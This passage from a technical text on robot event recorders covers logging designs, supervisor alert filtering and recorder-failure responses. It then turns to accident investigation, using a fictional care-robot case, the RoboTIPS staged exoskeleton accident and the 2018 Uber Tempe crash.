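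The rule makes sense because a robot that waits for data from its recorder slows down when the disk does. Reading the log also competes with writing to it, so a user who asks many questions could cause gaps. And if the recorder's contents influence the robot, even just what it says to Rose, an investigator has to consider the recorder as a possible cause of the accident.

But the footnote overstates the difficulty, because the robot needs the data and not the recorder itself. The control software can send each decision to the recorder and also keep a copy in a small explanation buffer. At one decision a second and 2 kilobytes per decision, ten minutes of history take 1.2 megabytes. A question from Rose would work like this:

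1. Rose asks the robot why it left the kitchen.
2. The question-answering program finds the decision in the buffer, say number 7,312, and the robot speaks the answer.
3. The robot sends the question, the answer and the number 7,312 to the recorder as a new event. The draft's text fields for commands and replies could hold them.
4. An investigator can later compare the answer with decision 7,312 in the forensic log.

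The buffer cannot answer questions about yesterday. For those, an authorised person can consult a copy of the log outside the robot.

Strict passivity is an ideal. The draft allows the recorder to be a software module running alongside the robot's control system, where the two may compete for processor time and memory. The designer has to measure this effect and keep it small.

### Three designs

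A robot can write every event to one database, which both the display and the investigator query. Alternatively, it can have two separate loggers, with the display software and the recorder each collecting data from the robot independently. In a third design, the robot numbers each event once and sends copies of the same stream to a live display and a sealed recorder.

| | One store, two views | Two separate loggers | One copied stream |
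|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The display has to wait until the database has stored the event | Short | Short, provided that the display never waits for the recorder |
| Consistency | Both readers get the same entries | Entries can differ and are hard to match | Event numbers match, and gaps in them reveal losses |
| Shared failures | A full disk or a crashed database stops both | Few beyond the robot's power and network | The software that numbers and copies events |
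| Cost | Lowest | Highest, with two sets of software to maintain | Moderate |

Separate loggers protect best against losing the run-time and forensic logs at the same time. If each logger is down for one hour in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both are down together for only one hour in a million. A shared database with the same reliability would make both logs unavailable for one hour in 1,000. The real advantage of separate loggers is smaller, because a power cut or an overloaded network can disable both.

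The weakness of separate copies is that they may not match. In ROS 2, a program publishes messages on a named channel, called a topic, and each subscribing program normally receives its own copy over the network. In *ros2probe*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested how far two copies can differ by deliberately dropping 10 per cent of the network traffic. The subscribing program lost 9.2 per cent of its messages and the recording tool rosbag2 lost 11.1 per cent, but they mostly lost different messages. The recording contained about 91 of every 100 messages that the program never received.

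This could seriously mislead an investigator. The forensic log might contain a clear image of Rose on the floor that the robot's decision software never received. The supervisor's display might not have shown the image either, though an investigator could infer from the log that it had. Each program should therefore log the numbers of the messages it received, and the decision software should log which image it used.

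*A Practical Proprioceptive Data Collection Utility for the Unitree GO1* (2026) describes a small system that copies one data stream for both recording and live monitoring. A program on a computer connected to a four-legged robot receives the robot's state about 50 times a second. It writes every new state to a file and, 20 times a second, outputs live sensor readings and the connection status. A packet counter reveals gaps. The time stamps show when the computer detected each packet, not when the robot generated it, so an investigator has to allow for network and computer delays.

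*Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing* (2025) describes a similar division on a driverless racing car. A base station receives only critical data, such as the planned path and steering errors, and a person there can trigger a safe stop. The recording contains all of the car's ROS data.

A single log stream, copied to both the recorder and the display, is the best starting point for most robots that work among people. The recorder should receive its copy over a cable inside the robot, and the display can get a filtered copy over Wi-Fi. A few signals, such as supply voltage and motor current, should bypass the copying software so that the recorder still logs them if that software crashes. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable safeguard on a small satellite that ran ROS 2, where a simple second processor could still collect basic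 data if the main computer failed to start.

### Filtering 90,000 values an hour

Suppose Rose's robot makes one decision a second, considers five options each time and gives each option five scores:

5 options × 5 scores × 3,600 decisions = 90,000 values an hour

A supervisor of 12 robots would receive over a million values an hour, or 300 a second. The recorder should keep all of them, since at 4 bytes each they take only 0.36 MB per robot per hour. The supervisor needs the changes that could call for action:

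- The robot chooses a different option. The display updates the planned path without an alert.
- The chosen option would bring the robot within 1.5 metres of Rose. The display raises an alert.
- No option satisfies the protective rules. The display raises an alert.
- Nothing has changed. The robot still sends a short signal every second, so that the supervisor can tell a quiet robot from a broken connection.

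A simple threshold can produce a burst of alerts when a value hovers around it. The table compares a simple threshold with a rule that raises an alert below 1.5 metres but clears it only above 1.8 metres.

| Decision | Chosen route | Predicted distance from Rose | Simple threshold | Separate clearing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hall | 2.10 m | No alert | No alert |
| 2 | Hall | 1.48 m | New alert | New alert |
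| 3 | Hall | 1.53 m | Alert clears | Alert stays |
| 4 | Hall | 1.46 m | New alert | Alert stays |
| 5 | Kitchen | 1.95 m | Alert clears, path changes | Alert clears, path changes |

Over these five seconds, the recorder stores 125 scores, while the supervisor gets one alert and one new path. If each robot changes its path 30 times and raises one alert an hour, 12 robots produce 360 silent path updates and 12 alerts an hour, or one alert every five minutes on average.

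The filter should compare each value with the last one it displayed, not with the last one it received. Suppose it receives one temperature reading a minute and ignores changes below 0.5 degrees, while a motor warms by 0.1 degrees a minute. A filter that compares consecutive readings never reports a change, although the motor is 12 degrees hotter after two hours. The display would update every five minutes if the filter compared each reading with the displayed value instead.

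ROPOD's filters can discard insignificant changes before the data reach storage. In a shared system, such filters should apply only to the stream sent to the display. Otherwise, a poorly chosen threshold could remove data from the forensic log as well. *Autonomous mobile robot operations logistics* (2026), a dataset from a working mobile robot, includes both filtered and raw data. One table lists dispatch events with only the details that changed, and another contains the raw robot states.

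### Recording what the supervisor saw

A complete record of the robot may not explain why the supervisor failed to intervene, or intervened wrongly. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes a driverless car that stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended. No crash occurred.

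The assistant may have received an old or blurred picture, or one in which another vehicle hid the signals. Or the picture may have been clear and the assistant misread it. The car's original camera images cannot settle this, because the assistant may have received a smaller or later version. For each alert or question, the log should therefore contain:

- the event numbers behind it and the exact words or symbols on the screen
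- the image that the supervisor received, and its age at that moment
- the times at which the robot sent the message, the screen displayed it and the supervisor responded
- which robot the supervisor had selected, and whether another window covered the message
- the versions of the display software and the filter rules
- the supervisor's answer, command or acknowledgement

Filming the screen is the simplest way to record all this, but with a home robot it would store images of Rose's flat on the supervisor's computer. Instead, the robot can store each image exactly as it sent it, and the supervisor's computer can log only the image number and a hash of the received file. An investigator can then match the log to the stored images and rebuild the screen with the same version of the display software. The event numbers also put messages in order when the robot's clock and the computer's clock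 disagree.

The control-room log needs the same protection as the robot's, since the operator has a motive to edit it. The log can show that an alert was on the screen but not that the supervisor looked at it. Eye tracking would give better evidence of that, but it is intrusive, and someone can look at a warning without taking it in.

Recording should continue after the incident. The NTSB reports that a Waymo car struck a student, who suffered minor injuries. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb. An investigator with only the car's final position would be wrong about where it stopped after the impact.

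### How logging can slow or alter the robot

A recorder that subscribes to ROS 2 topics can affect the robot even if it never sends a command, because it adds traffic. Each subscriber gets its own copy of every message, so the recorder adds the message size multiplied by the number of messages a second. A stream of depth images that uses 147 megabits a second with one subscriber uses about 294 when a recorder also subscribes.

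Yu and colleagues measured what happens when the network cannot carry the extra copy. The table shows the share of messages lost by the program meant to receive them.

| Data and connection | Without an observer | With a tool that measures one topic's message rate | With rosbag2 recording every topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth images, 147 Mbit/s, cable | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Several cameras and other sensors, 830 Mbit/s, cable | 0% | 38.5% | 75.5% |
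| 3D point clouds, 103 Mbit/s, wireless with lost messages resent | 0% | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| Depth images, 147 Mbit/s, wireless with lost messages resent | 1.8% | 41.8% | 41.8% |

In the second row, the measuring tool monitored a single topic that used 435 megabits a second. Added to the original 830, this exceeded the cable's usable capacity of about 940. A live display that subscribed to one large camera stream could also overload the cable. The data went from one laptop to another, so a robot that runs everything on one computer would not have this problem, though it could still run short of processing time.

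Storage can be a bottleneck too. On a Raspberry Pi, the small computer that ROPOD used as a recorder, the memory card could not keep up with 500 messages of 64 kilobytes each per second, and unsaved messages piled up in RAM. At 1,000 messages a second, recording was impossible. *Boxi* (2025) describes a sensor unit that produces about 25 GB in 10 minutes, or roughly 42 MB a second. The unit spreads the recording over several computers and stores mostly raw data to avoid processing it at the same time.

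*ros2probe* avoids the extra copy by reading network packets as they pass. Its recordings matched the messages the receiving program got, and it caused no measurable additional loss. Yu and colleagues tested their own tool, so an independent comparison would be useful. The method would leave gaps in a forensic log because it cannot capture messages that programs on one computer exchange through shared memory. It would also miss a list of rejected options that the robot publishes only for the recorder, because ROS 2 doesn't transmit messages on a topic with no subscribers.

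Tracing adds less overhead than copying messages, because it stores only short records of when software published a message or started a task. *ros2_tracing* (Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais, 2022) found that tracing delayed messages by 0.0033 milliseconds on average. The test used a desktop computer tuned for predictable timing, with one sender and one receiver, so the delay may be longer on a busy robot. *Message Flow Analysis with Complex Causal Links for Distributed ROS 2 Systems* (2022) tested a longer chain that took about 260 milliseconds end to end and also found that tracing added little delay. *ros2_tracing* lists other monitoring tools that increased processor use by between 15 and 515 per cent.

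A trace supplements a recording rather than replacing it, because it does not contain the messages. The messages reveal a delay but not its cause, which the trace can show. In one example, a task that should have run every 100 milliseconds ran after 107.8 milliseconds, and the trace showed that it had waited 9.9 milliseconds for a free processor.

Such delays can change what a robot does. Lütkebohle had earlier investigated a mobile robot that avoided obstacles inconsistently because its sensor processing and motion control were not synchronised. The size of the effect depended on how the operating system shared processor time. A logger also competes for that time, so switching it on could make a fault like this appear or disappear. Engineers should test the robot with the same logging it will use in service.

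Some logging work can be postponed until after recording. Lupu and colleagues found that compressing a 5 GB recording to about 4 GB delayed its completion by around ten minutes. An interruption could also have left the data difficult to recover. They instead compressed the data after recording, before transmission. A robot can similarly compress its logs at the charging station. Reserving a processor core for the recorder also helps if the control software doesn't need it.

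### When the disk fills up or the recorder fails

A recorder can fail while the rest of the robot works normally. The designer has to choose the response in advance.

| Response | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The user keeps the robot's help | An accident would leave no forensic log, and the operator has little reason to hurry the repair |
| Restrict operation | The robot can still do low-risk tasks | The designer has to decide which tasks these are, and users have to understand why the robot refuses others |
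| Stop | The robot does no further work without a record | Stopping can cause harm, and an operator may be tempted to bypass the check |

For a care robot, restricting operation is usually the best choice. If Rose's robot shut down completely because of a faulty memory card, it could not call for help if she fell. It should stay able to call for help, but drive more slowly and refuse tasks that involve touching her. A robot that is already lifting a patient has to put the patient down safely before it stops.

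Suppose a company runs 12 robots for 10 hours a day and each recorder fails once in 1,000 hours. A recorder in the fleet would then fail about every eight days. If every failure stopped a robot until the next day, clients would regularly be without help, so spare recorders may be worth buying. If the company instead lets robots with failed recorders keep working in a restricted mode, a time limit on the repair prevents that mode from becoming permanent.

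A disk fills up more slowly than a crash happens, so the recorder has time to save the most important data. It must never delete locked data to make room. If locked incidents use up the space, the recorder should save fewer new images before it stops recording decisions, commands or changes of control. A reserve of 100 MB would hold five days of the scores in the example above plus motor records every two seconds.

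The robot cannot respond to an undetected failure. Lupu's satellite had a watchdog, a hardware timer that restarted the flight computer unless its lowest-priority task responded at least once every 10 seconds. If a higher-priority task got stuck and used all the processing time, the lowest-priority task could not run, and the timer expired. A recorder needs a stricter check because its program may keep running when the disk is full. It should send a "working" signal only after writing a test entry to permanent storage and reading it back.

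This signal travels out of the recorder, so it is a small exception to the one-way rule. It should go to the supervisor and to a simple safety monitor that can restrict the robot, and it should carry none of the log's contents. Without it, there would be no basis for choosing whether to continue, restrict or stop the robot.

If the live display fails, the robot should stop any task whose safety depends on a supervisor, because nobody can step in, even if the forensic log is intact. If the recorder also fails, the robot should move to a safe position and wait, leaving on any call-for-help function that still works.

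### Choosing and testing a system

The right combination depends mainly on how much harm the robot could do and whether the designer can change its software.

| Robot | Logging design | If the recorder fails |
|---|---|---|
| A slow transport robot in an area without people | One store with two views, because a short loss of both does little harm | Finish the trip, then wait for repair |
| A care robot with a remote supervisor | One copied stream, a filter for the display and a separate explanation buffer | Restrict operation, but keep the call for help |
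| A robot that lifts patients | One copied stream, plus a second recorder for forces, commands and emergency stops | Complete or reverse the lift safely, then stop if either recorder is still out of action |
| An existing robot whose software the designer cannot change | Two loggers, with packet capture where the network allows it | Restrict operation by procedure, since the robot may not react to the recorder's signal |

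Acceptance tests should use the robot's real workload. To test the satellite's power supply, Lupu and her co-authors ran an endless calculation that used more power on average than the real software. But the real training program caused brief spikes in current that the calculation had not, and the computer lost power after running it for about 30 seconds. Tests with artificial messages could likewise miss the moments when logging interferes with the robot. The limits below suit the examples in this section, and a designer would adjust them to the robot's risks.

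| Test | The system passes if |
|---|---|
| Repeat the same tasks with logging off and on, at the highest expected load | Decision times, stopping distances and message losses stay within limits set beforehand |
| Trigger an alert while the recorder is saving a detailed incident | The alert reaches the screen within 2 seconds and the recorder loses no decision |
| Block one camera image on its way to the decision software but not to the recorder | An investigator can tell from the log that the software never received it |
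| Ask the robot "Why did you do that?" once a second for ten minutes | The recorder has no gaps, and each answer refers to the correct decision |
| Disconnect the recorder and ask again | The robot still answers, and the supervisor receives a recorder alarm within 10 seconds |
| Fill the disk, then freeze the recorder's program | The robot takes the planned action in both cases, and locked data remain intact |
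| Film the supervisor's screen during a staged fault, then ask someone else to rebuild it from the logs | The rebuilt screen matches the film at every alert and command |

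## Reconstructing an incident from the log

Investigators need more than a log to explain an accident, even if the log is complete and nobody has tampered with it. They have to secure it, put its entries in order alongside evidence from outside the robot, and work out which of several possible causes made a difference.

### The steps of an investigation

In 2020, Winfield and colleagues drafted a framework for investigating accidents involving robots that work among people. It has four stages: gathering information, analysing the facts, drawing conclusions and, if necessary, applying remedies. For a robot with a recorder, the work up to the conclusions consists of seven steps.

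1. **Make the scene safe.** Help the injured person, then stop the robot from moving. An emergency stop is better than pulling out the battery, which might also cut the recorder's power. Rescuers need to know how to free someone from a robot that has lost power.
2. **Preserve the data.** Lock the recorder, photograph the robot and its surroundings, copy the log and note the hash of the copy. Then collect evidence from other devices, such as the home hub and the supervisor's computer, starting with whichever will overwrite its data soonest. Block software updates and tests on the robot.
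3. **Align the clocks.** Find events that two devices both recorded, and use them to convert all times to one clock.
4. **Build a timeline.** Give the source of each event and the certainty of its time. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, propose a report form that marks dates as known, estimated or unknown. It also keeps the description of what the system did separate from suspected causes. Both habits suit a timeline.
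5. **Compare the robot's beliefs with outside evidence.** Witnesses, photographs and other devices can show whether the world was as the robot took it to be.
6. **Replay the decision**, if the recorder kept the exact inputs and software version. Replay it unchanged before altering anything.
7. **Test rival causes.** For each suspect, ask whether the accident would still have happened without it, and look for evidence that would distinguish it from the others.

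Investigators rarely get through these steps in a single pass, because a gap in the timeline may send them back to a witness.

Winfield and colleagues want a team of five: an independent lead investigator, independent experts on human-robot interaction and on robot hardware and software, a senior manager from the place where the accident happened, and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. The manager and the engineer know things that outsiders would take weeks to learn, but their employers have an interest in the result. It seems wise to let them explain the data but not choose which data the team sees.

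### Why-because analysis

To analyse the facts, the framework uses why-because analysis, a method developed by Peter Ladkin and others. The team first lists facts and links them to outcomes. It then draws a graph with the accident at the top and the causes of each event beneath it. The team applies a counterfactual test to each link, asking whether the upper event would still have happened if the lower one had not. The graph can also include "unevents", things that should have happened but did not.

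In Rose's fictional case, the graph has two accidents at the top: her fall, which the robot did not cause, and the robot's failure to raise the alarm. The robot had four ways to learn that she needed help.

| Route | Why it failed | Would repairing this alone have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot hears Rose call | It was too far away, probably because it did not know where she was | No, because it could not pass on an alarm without the home hub |
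| The robot's own sensors detect the fall | Disinfectant had almost certainly damaged them | No, for the same reason |
| Sensors in the flat detect the fall | Their data reached the robot through the hub, and that connection was failing | Possibly, if the repair restored the connection |
| Rose's bracelet sends an alarm | She was not wearing it | No, because its signal also went through the hub |

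The last column applies the counterfactual test to the paper's account. The test explains why the investigators recommend a backup connection first and list advice to the cleaner not to use disinfectant last of six. An investigator who stopped at the damaged sensors would have left the more important fault uncorrected.

The test is only as reliable as the facts used in it. Winfield and colleagues want forensic evidence to corroborate any causal claim that rests on a witness's account, since memory is unreliable. Michelle, the cleaner, thought the robot had been in the living room for most of her visit but could not really remember. The robot's position log could show whether she was right, provided the robot had estimated its position correctly.

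### The exoskeleton accident

RoboTIPS planned three mock accidents, with a care robot, an educational toy and an autonomous vehicle. The exoskeleton accident of February 2024 belongs to the same series. Volunteers acted it out at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, in a room fitted with shelves and boxes. They had no lines to learn and improvised within their roles:

- Paul, who wears the exoskeleton and lifts heavy boxes onto high shelves
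- Mike, a co-worker who scans the labels and supervises him
- a second supervisor, a senior manager and a paramedic
- a representative of the exoskeleton's manufacturer

Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole story in advance. The others knew their own parts and waited in a side room until the team called them, so that they saw the events for the first time. The two investigators arrived afterwards and knew only what type of robot was involved.

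In the story, Paul and Mike argue and scuffle, and Mike falls, hurts his back and goes home. Paul ignores advice to take a break and keeps working without a supervisor. A box then falls on his face, and the second supervisor finds him unconscious. The paramedic cannot move Paul's injured arm because the exoskeleton has gone stiff, and removing it takes some time.

The investigators inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed all six people and then read the log. They soon realised they had two accidents to explain.

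| Question | Witnesses | Log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Mike said that Paul had pushed him on purpose, using the exoskeleton's strength. Paul denied it. | No arm movement during the scuffle, and no data from the muscle sensors | Perhaps not, with low confidence |
| Why did the box fall? | Paul said the exoskeleton had stopped responding normally. The manager thought Paul was upset and had made a wrong movement. | Every value dropped to zero | Loss of power, with high confidence |
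| Why was Paul working alone? | He had ignored advice and had not waited for a replacement supervisor | Nothing relevant | A breach of the company's safety rules |

The log was most useful for the second question, because it supported Paul's account over the manager's. It did not show why the power failed, and the paper reports no cause. The power loss does not fully rule out the manager's explanation, since an upset man may work unsafely and also have a faulty machine.

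The log was weaker evidence about the scuffle than it appeared. It recorded only one reading a second, so it could have missed a quick shove, and Paul could have pushed from the shoulder while barely moving his elbows. The missing muscle-sensor data might have helped.

The investigators also found the log hard to read. Neither was an expert on exoskeletons, and they asked for a tool that could plot values over time or animate them. They proposed adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry to show that the robot is powered up and working, so that records containing only zeros would no longer be ambiguous.

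Their recommendations for the machine and the workplace included a minimum distance between the wearer and co-workers, a binding rule that work stops when a senior manager says so, and a mechanism to keep the exoskeleton from freezing under load if the power fails.

The investigators later wished they had read the log before the interviews, so that they could have asked more precise questions. But they also saw a risk in this, because a log is persuasive and records only part of what happened. One solution is to hold a first round of open interviews while a colleague reads the log separately. The interviewer can then return with specific questions, and the witnesses' first accounts remain independent of the data.

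### What a staged accident can prove

In a staged accident, unlike a real one, the organisers know what happened, so they can compare the investigators' conclusions with the script and the actual events. The investigators identified the power failure and concluded that it had happened while Paul was lifting a box. This was true in the script, but for safety the team had cut the power when he was not moving one. The investigators must therefore have got that detail from the witnesses rather than the log.

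The exercise shows that people who did not see an accident can use a recorder's data to choose between conflicting accounts. It also exposed practical problems, such as the missing muscle data, that a review on paper might not have found. But it does not show how much the recorder improved the investigation, because no second team investigated the same accident without the log. It covered only one accident, and its two investigators did in a day what would normally take weeks or months. Winfield and colleagues accept that such an event is not strictly repeatable.

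The people involved were not fully independent either. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had co-written the 2020 framework, and one of the paper's authors played the manufacturer's representative. None of the volunteers risked losing a job or going to court, so they had much less reason than real witnesses to lie or stay silent.

For a stronger test, researchers could film one staged accident and give the evidence to perhaps 20 teams, half with the log and half without. Judges who did not know which teams had the log could score each report against the script. Adding a false log entry would test whether investigators trust the recorder too much.

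### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

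The car detected her with radar and lidar, which measures distance using laser light. The system classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" (unknown), then predicted where it would go.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static | Lidar detects her |
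| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane | System plans to slow down for a right turn (3.6 s) |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | System plans to steer around her |
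| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the system suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Suppression ends, and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after | 37 | | | Operator brakes |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it treated her as stationary. Once a classification had lasted long enough to build up a new history, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or a bicycle normally would. It therefore tracked a person crossing the road for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross it.

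Uber's driving system finally recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. When the delay ended, the system still did not brake hard, because it was designed to brake at maximum force only if that could prevent the collision completely.

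A rough calculation shows how much the wrong predictions mattered. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² every second, so reaching the maximum took 1.4 seconds. From 44.6 mph, or 19.9 m/s, the stopping distance was:

- while the braking built up: 19.9 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ ÷ 6 = 25.6 m, after which the car was still moving at 15.0 m/s
- at full braking: 15.0² ÷ (2 × 7) = 16.1 m
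- in total: about 42 m

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the collision and 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before it. If the system had predicted her path correctly when it first classified her as a bicycle, it could have stopped in time without exceeding its own limits. The calculation assumes a flat road and brakes that respond instantly.

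### What a record of position and braking would have missed

The car slowed from 44.6 to 39 mph in the last two and a half seconds before impact, mostly or entirely for the right turn at the next junction. The system had made that plan 3.6 seconds before impact, when it had not calculated that the woman was in the car's path. With only position, speed and braking, investigators would have seen the slowing but not the plan, and could easily have concluded that the car detected her late and braked too gently.

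The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away, and the system reported no sensor failures during the trip. Without these records, investigators might also have blamed the sensors and recommended better ones. The useful remedy was in the software, which Uber later changed to keep an object's history when its classification changed.

Volvo's recording modules were close to this hypothetical limited recorder. They kept between 8 and 15 seconds of data, mainly on the car's motion. Investigators found these data consistent with Uber's, which is good evidence for the speeds but not for the classifications, since those came only from Uber. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied a summary of the relevant events and, on request, a playback of the sensor data. The record reflected badly on Uber, which makes deliberate editing less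 likely, but an independent copy would have been better.

Investigators also needed outside evidence to check the operator's account. She told them that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet's log showed no interaction for the last 19 minutes. Her streaming account had been playing a television show throughout the trip, and a camera inside the car showed her looking down from about 6 seconds until 1 second before impact. The camera did not show the phone in use, so the records were more convincing together than any of them would have been alone.

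### Causes in design and supervision

Investigators could reconstruct the last six seconds before the crash from the car's log, but they needed interviews and company records to find out why Uber had put such a car on the road with one distracted operator.

| Factor | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The software discarded an object's history when it changed the classification | The car's log, and Uber's description of the design |
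| The design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk | Uber's description of the design |
| The system delayed emergency braking and would not brake hard merely to reduce the impact | The car's log and the design limits |
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking were switched off during automated driving | Information from Uber and Volvo |
| One operator did the work that two had done until autumn 2017 | Company records |
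| Uber rarely checked the videos of its operators | Company records and interviews |
| Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan | Company records |

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB's purpose was to prevent further accidents, not to decide liability.

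Volvo simulated the crash with its own safety systems switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This strongly suggests that switching those systems off mattered, but the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian function was meant to work.

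Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. The new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because the software had changed in many ways, the replay cannot show which changes would have prevented the crash. Uber's engineers also knew about the crash when they improved the software. To test a single cause, they would have needed to rerun the original version with only that feature changed, for example by making it keep the object's history.

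### Common errors in reading a log

**Clock drift.** Suppose Rose's robot and her home hub both record the robot leaving its charger in the morning and returning in the afternoon.

| Event | Robot's clock | Hub's clock | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the charger | 09:00:00 | 09:00:02 | 2 s |
| Returns to the charger | 15:00:00 | 15:00:08 | 8 s |

The robot's clock loses 6 seconds in 6 hours, or 1 second an hour. The robot logs that it entered the kitchen at 13:30:00. By then, the difference is 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 seconds, so the hub's clock read 13:30:06.5. A floor sensor connected to the hub recorded Rose's fall at 13:30:04, so the robot entered 2.5 seconds after she fell. Without the correction, it would seem to have entered 4 seconds before the fall and might be thought to have startled her.

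This assumes that the clock drifted evenly. A robot that reconnects to a network may suddenly reset its clock, so investigators should check the result against a third shared event.

**Investigators can mistake a missing record for a missing event.** In Tempe, the Volvo module that records the activity of the driver-assistance systems contained no data on them from that trip. Someone might infer that the systems had failed to detect the pedestrian, but they were switched off. Before concluding that an event did not happen, investigators should check whether the recorder would have stored it. They can test this by searching the log for a similar event that certainly took place. For example, if the log has no entry for Rose's fall, they can check whether it has one for the neighbour walking in.

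**Mistaking a logged reason for a cause.** The Volvo tightened the driver's seat belt 1.7 seconds after the impact because its software had detected a possible departure from the road. The car had not left the road, and the NTSB concluded from the timing that a second contact with the pedestrian had triggered the function. The logged reason correctly described the state of the software, but an investigator who took it as a fact about the car would have wrongly concluded that the car left the road. To check an entry such as "turned left: obstacle detected", investigators likewise need evidence of the obstacle and, if they can replay the decision, a run without it to see whether the robot still turns.

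Summaries of a log can contain errors. One sentence in the *Vehicle Automation Report* gives "other" as the system's first classification, but the report's table begins with "vehicle". A timeline should therefore cite the original log entries.

In hindsight, the changing classifications in the Tempe table look like an obvious warning, because the reader knows that the "other" object is a person who is about to die. They would be much less striking if the system often did the same with harmless objects. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so engineers could have looked for the pattern in logs of ordinary trips. If it was common, it would be more useful to ask why nobody had treated it as a hazard before.

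Hindsight also affects judgements about people. On the dashboard video, the woman becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much better than the video suggested. In a police test, an officer driving at 5 mph saw a stand-in from 194 metres away. But that officer was looking for a pedestrian, and an operator on a routine trip would not have expected one. The NTSB was suitably cautious in concluding that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

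A good safeguard is to work forwards through the timeline and write down, for each moment, only the information available to the robot or the person by then.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a robot stopping a few centimetres from someone. Airlines and hospitals investigate hundreds or thousands of minor incidents and near misses a year. These can have the same causes as serious accidents, and witnesses may speak more freely when nobody has been hurt.

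The Tempe records contain several warnings of this kind. About 23 minutes before the crash, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without consequences. Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used video from the inward-facing cameras to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, but it had no regular process for finding violations and usually checked the video only after someone had reported a possible one.

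Organisations that deal with AI incidents disagree on whether to count near misses. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is based mainly on harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts "near harm". They know of no widely adopted system for monitoring AI near misses. A care company that keeps only the reports it has to file could therefore lose its most useful warnings.

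Many near misses will be discovered only if people report them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. The figure may be quite different for robots, but it is another reason to let residents and carers lock the log themselves, even after a near miss.

Much of the evidence is outside the robot, which makes it hard to preserve. Sidhu and colleagues call for records of the technical and organisational context. For Rose's robot, these records could disappear in the following ways.

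| Evidence | How it could disappear | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Software version, settings and permissions | An update replaces them overnight | A dated record of every change, and a copy of the old version |
| What the user asked and what the robot did | The care company can see only part of the exchange | The robot's own record, locked before the buffer overwrites it |
| Data from the hub, the network and other companies' services | Each company deletes its data on its own schedule | A request to every company on the same day |
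| Safety rules, approvals and staffing | Managers revise the documents after the event | Dated copies of the versions in force |
| Reports from carers and neighbours | People forget, or hear one another's accounts | Short separate statements, taken quickly |

Keeping more of this evidence means keeping more information about people who have come to no harm. Removing names only partly protects them. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data. After a minor near miss, a company could delete the images once an investigator has checked what happened, and keep the decisions, distances and speeds. Sidhu and colleagues propose monitoring guidelines and a report form, but their paper presents no trial of either.

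Comparing near-miss counts between months is fair only if the company divides each count by the hours its robots worked and the recorder's triggers stayed the same. If reports rise from two to ten a month after the company adds a report button, its robots have not necessarily become more dangerous.

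## Using logs to establish responsibility

### Cause, answerability, blame and liability

Knowing what caused an accident does not settle who is responsible or who is liable for it. Kacianka and colleagues treat these as three separate questions in their example of a broken vase. If a cat climbed in through an open window and knocked the vase over, the cat was the cause, but the person who left the window open might be responsible. If an earthquake broke it, nobody is responsible. If the robot broke it, responsibility depends on facts outside the robot's log. The owner may have ignored an instruction to keep the robot away from fragile objects, or the manufacturer may have sold it for rooms containing such objects without giving it a way to detect a vase.

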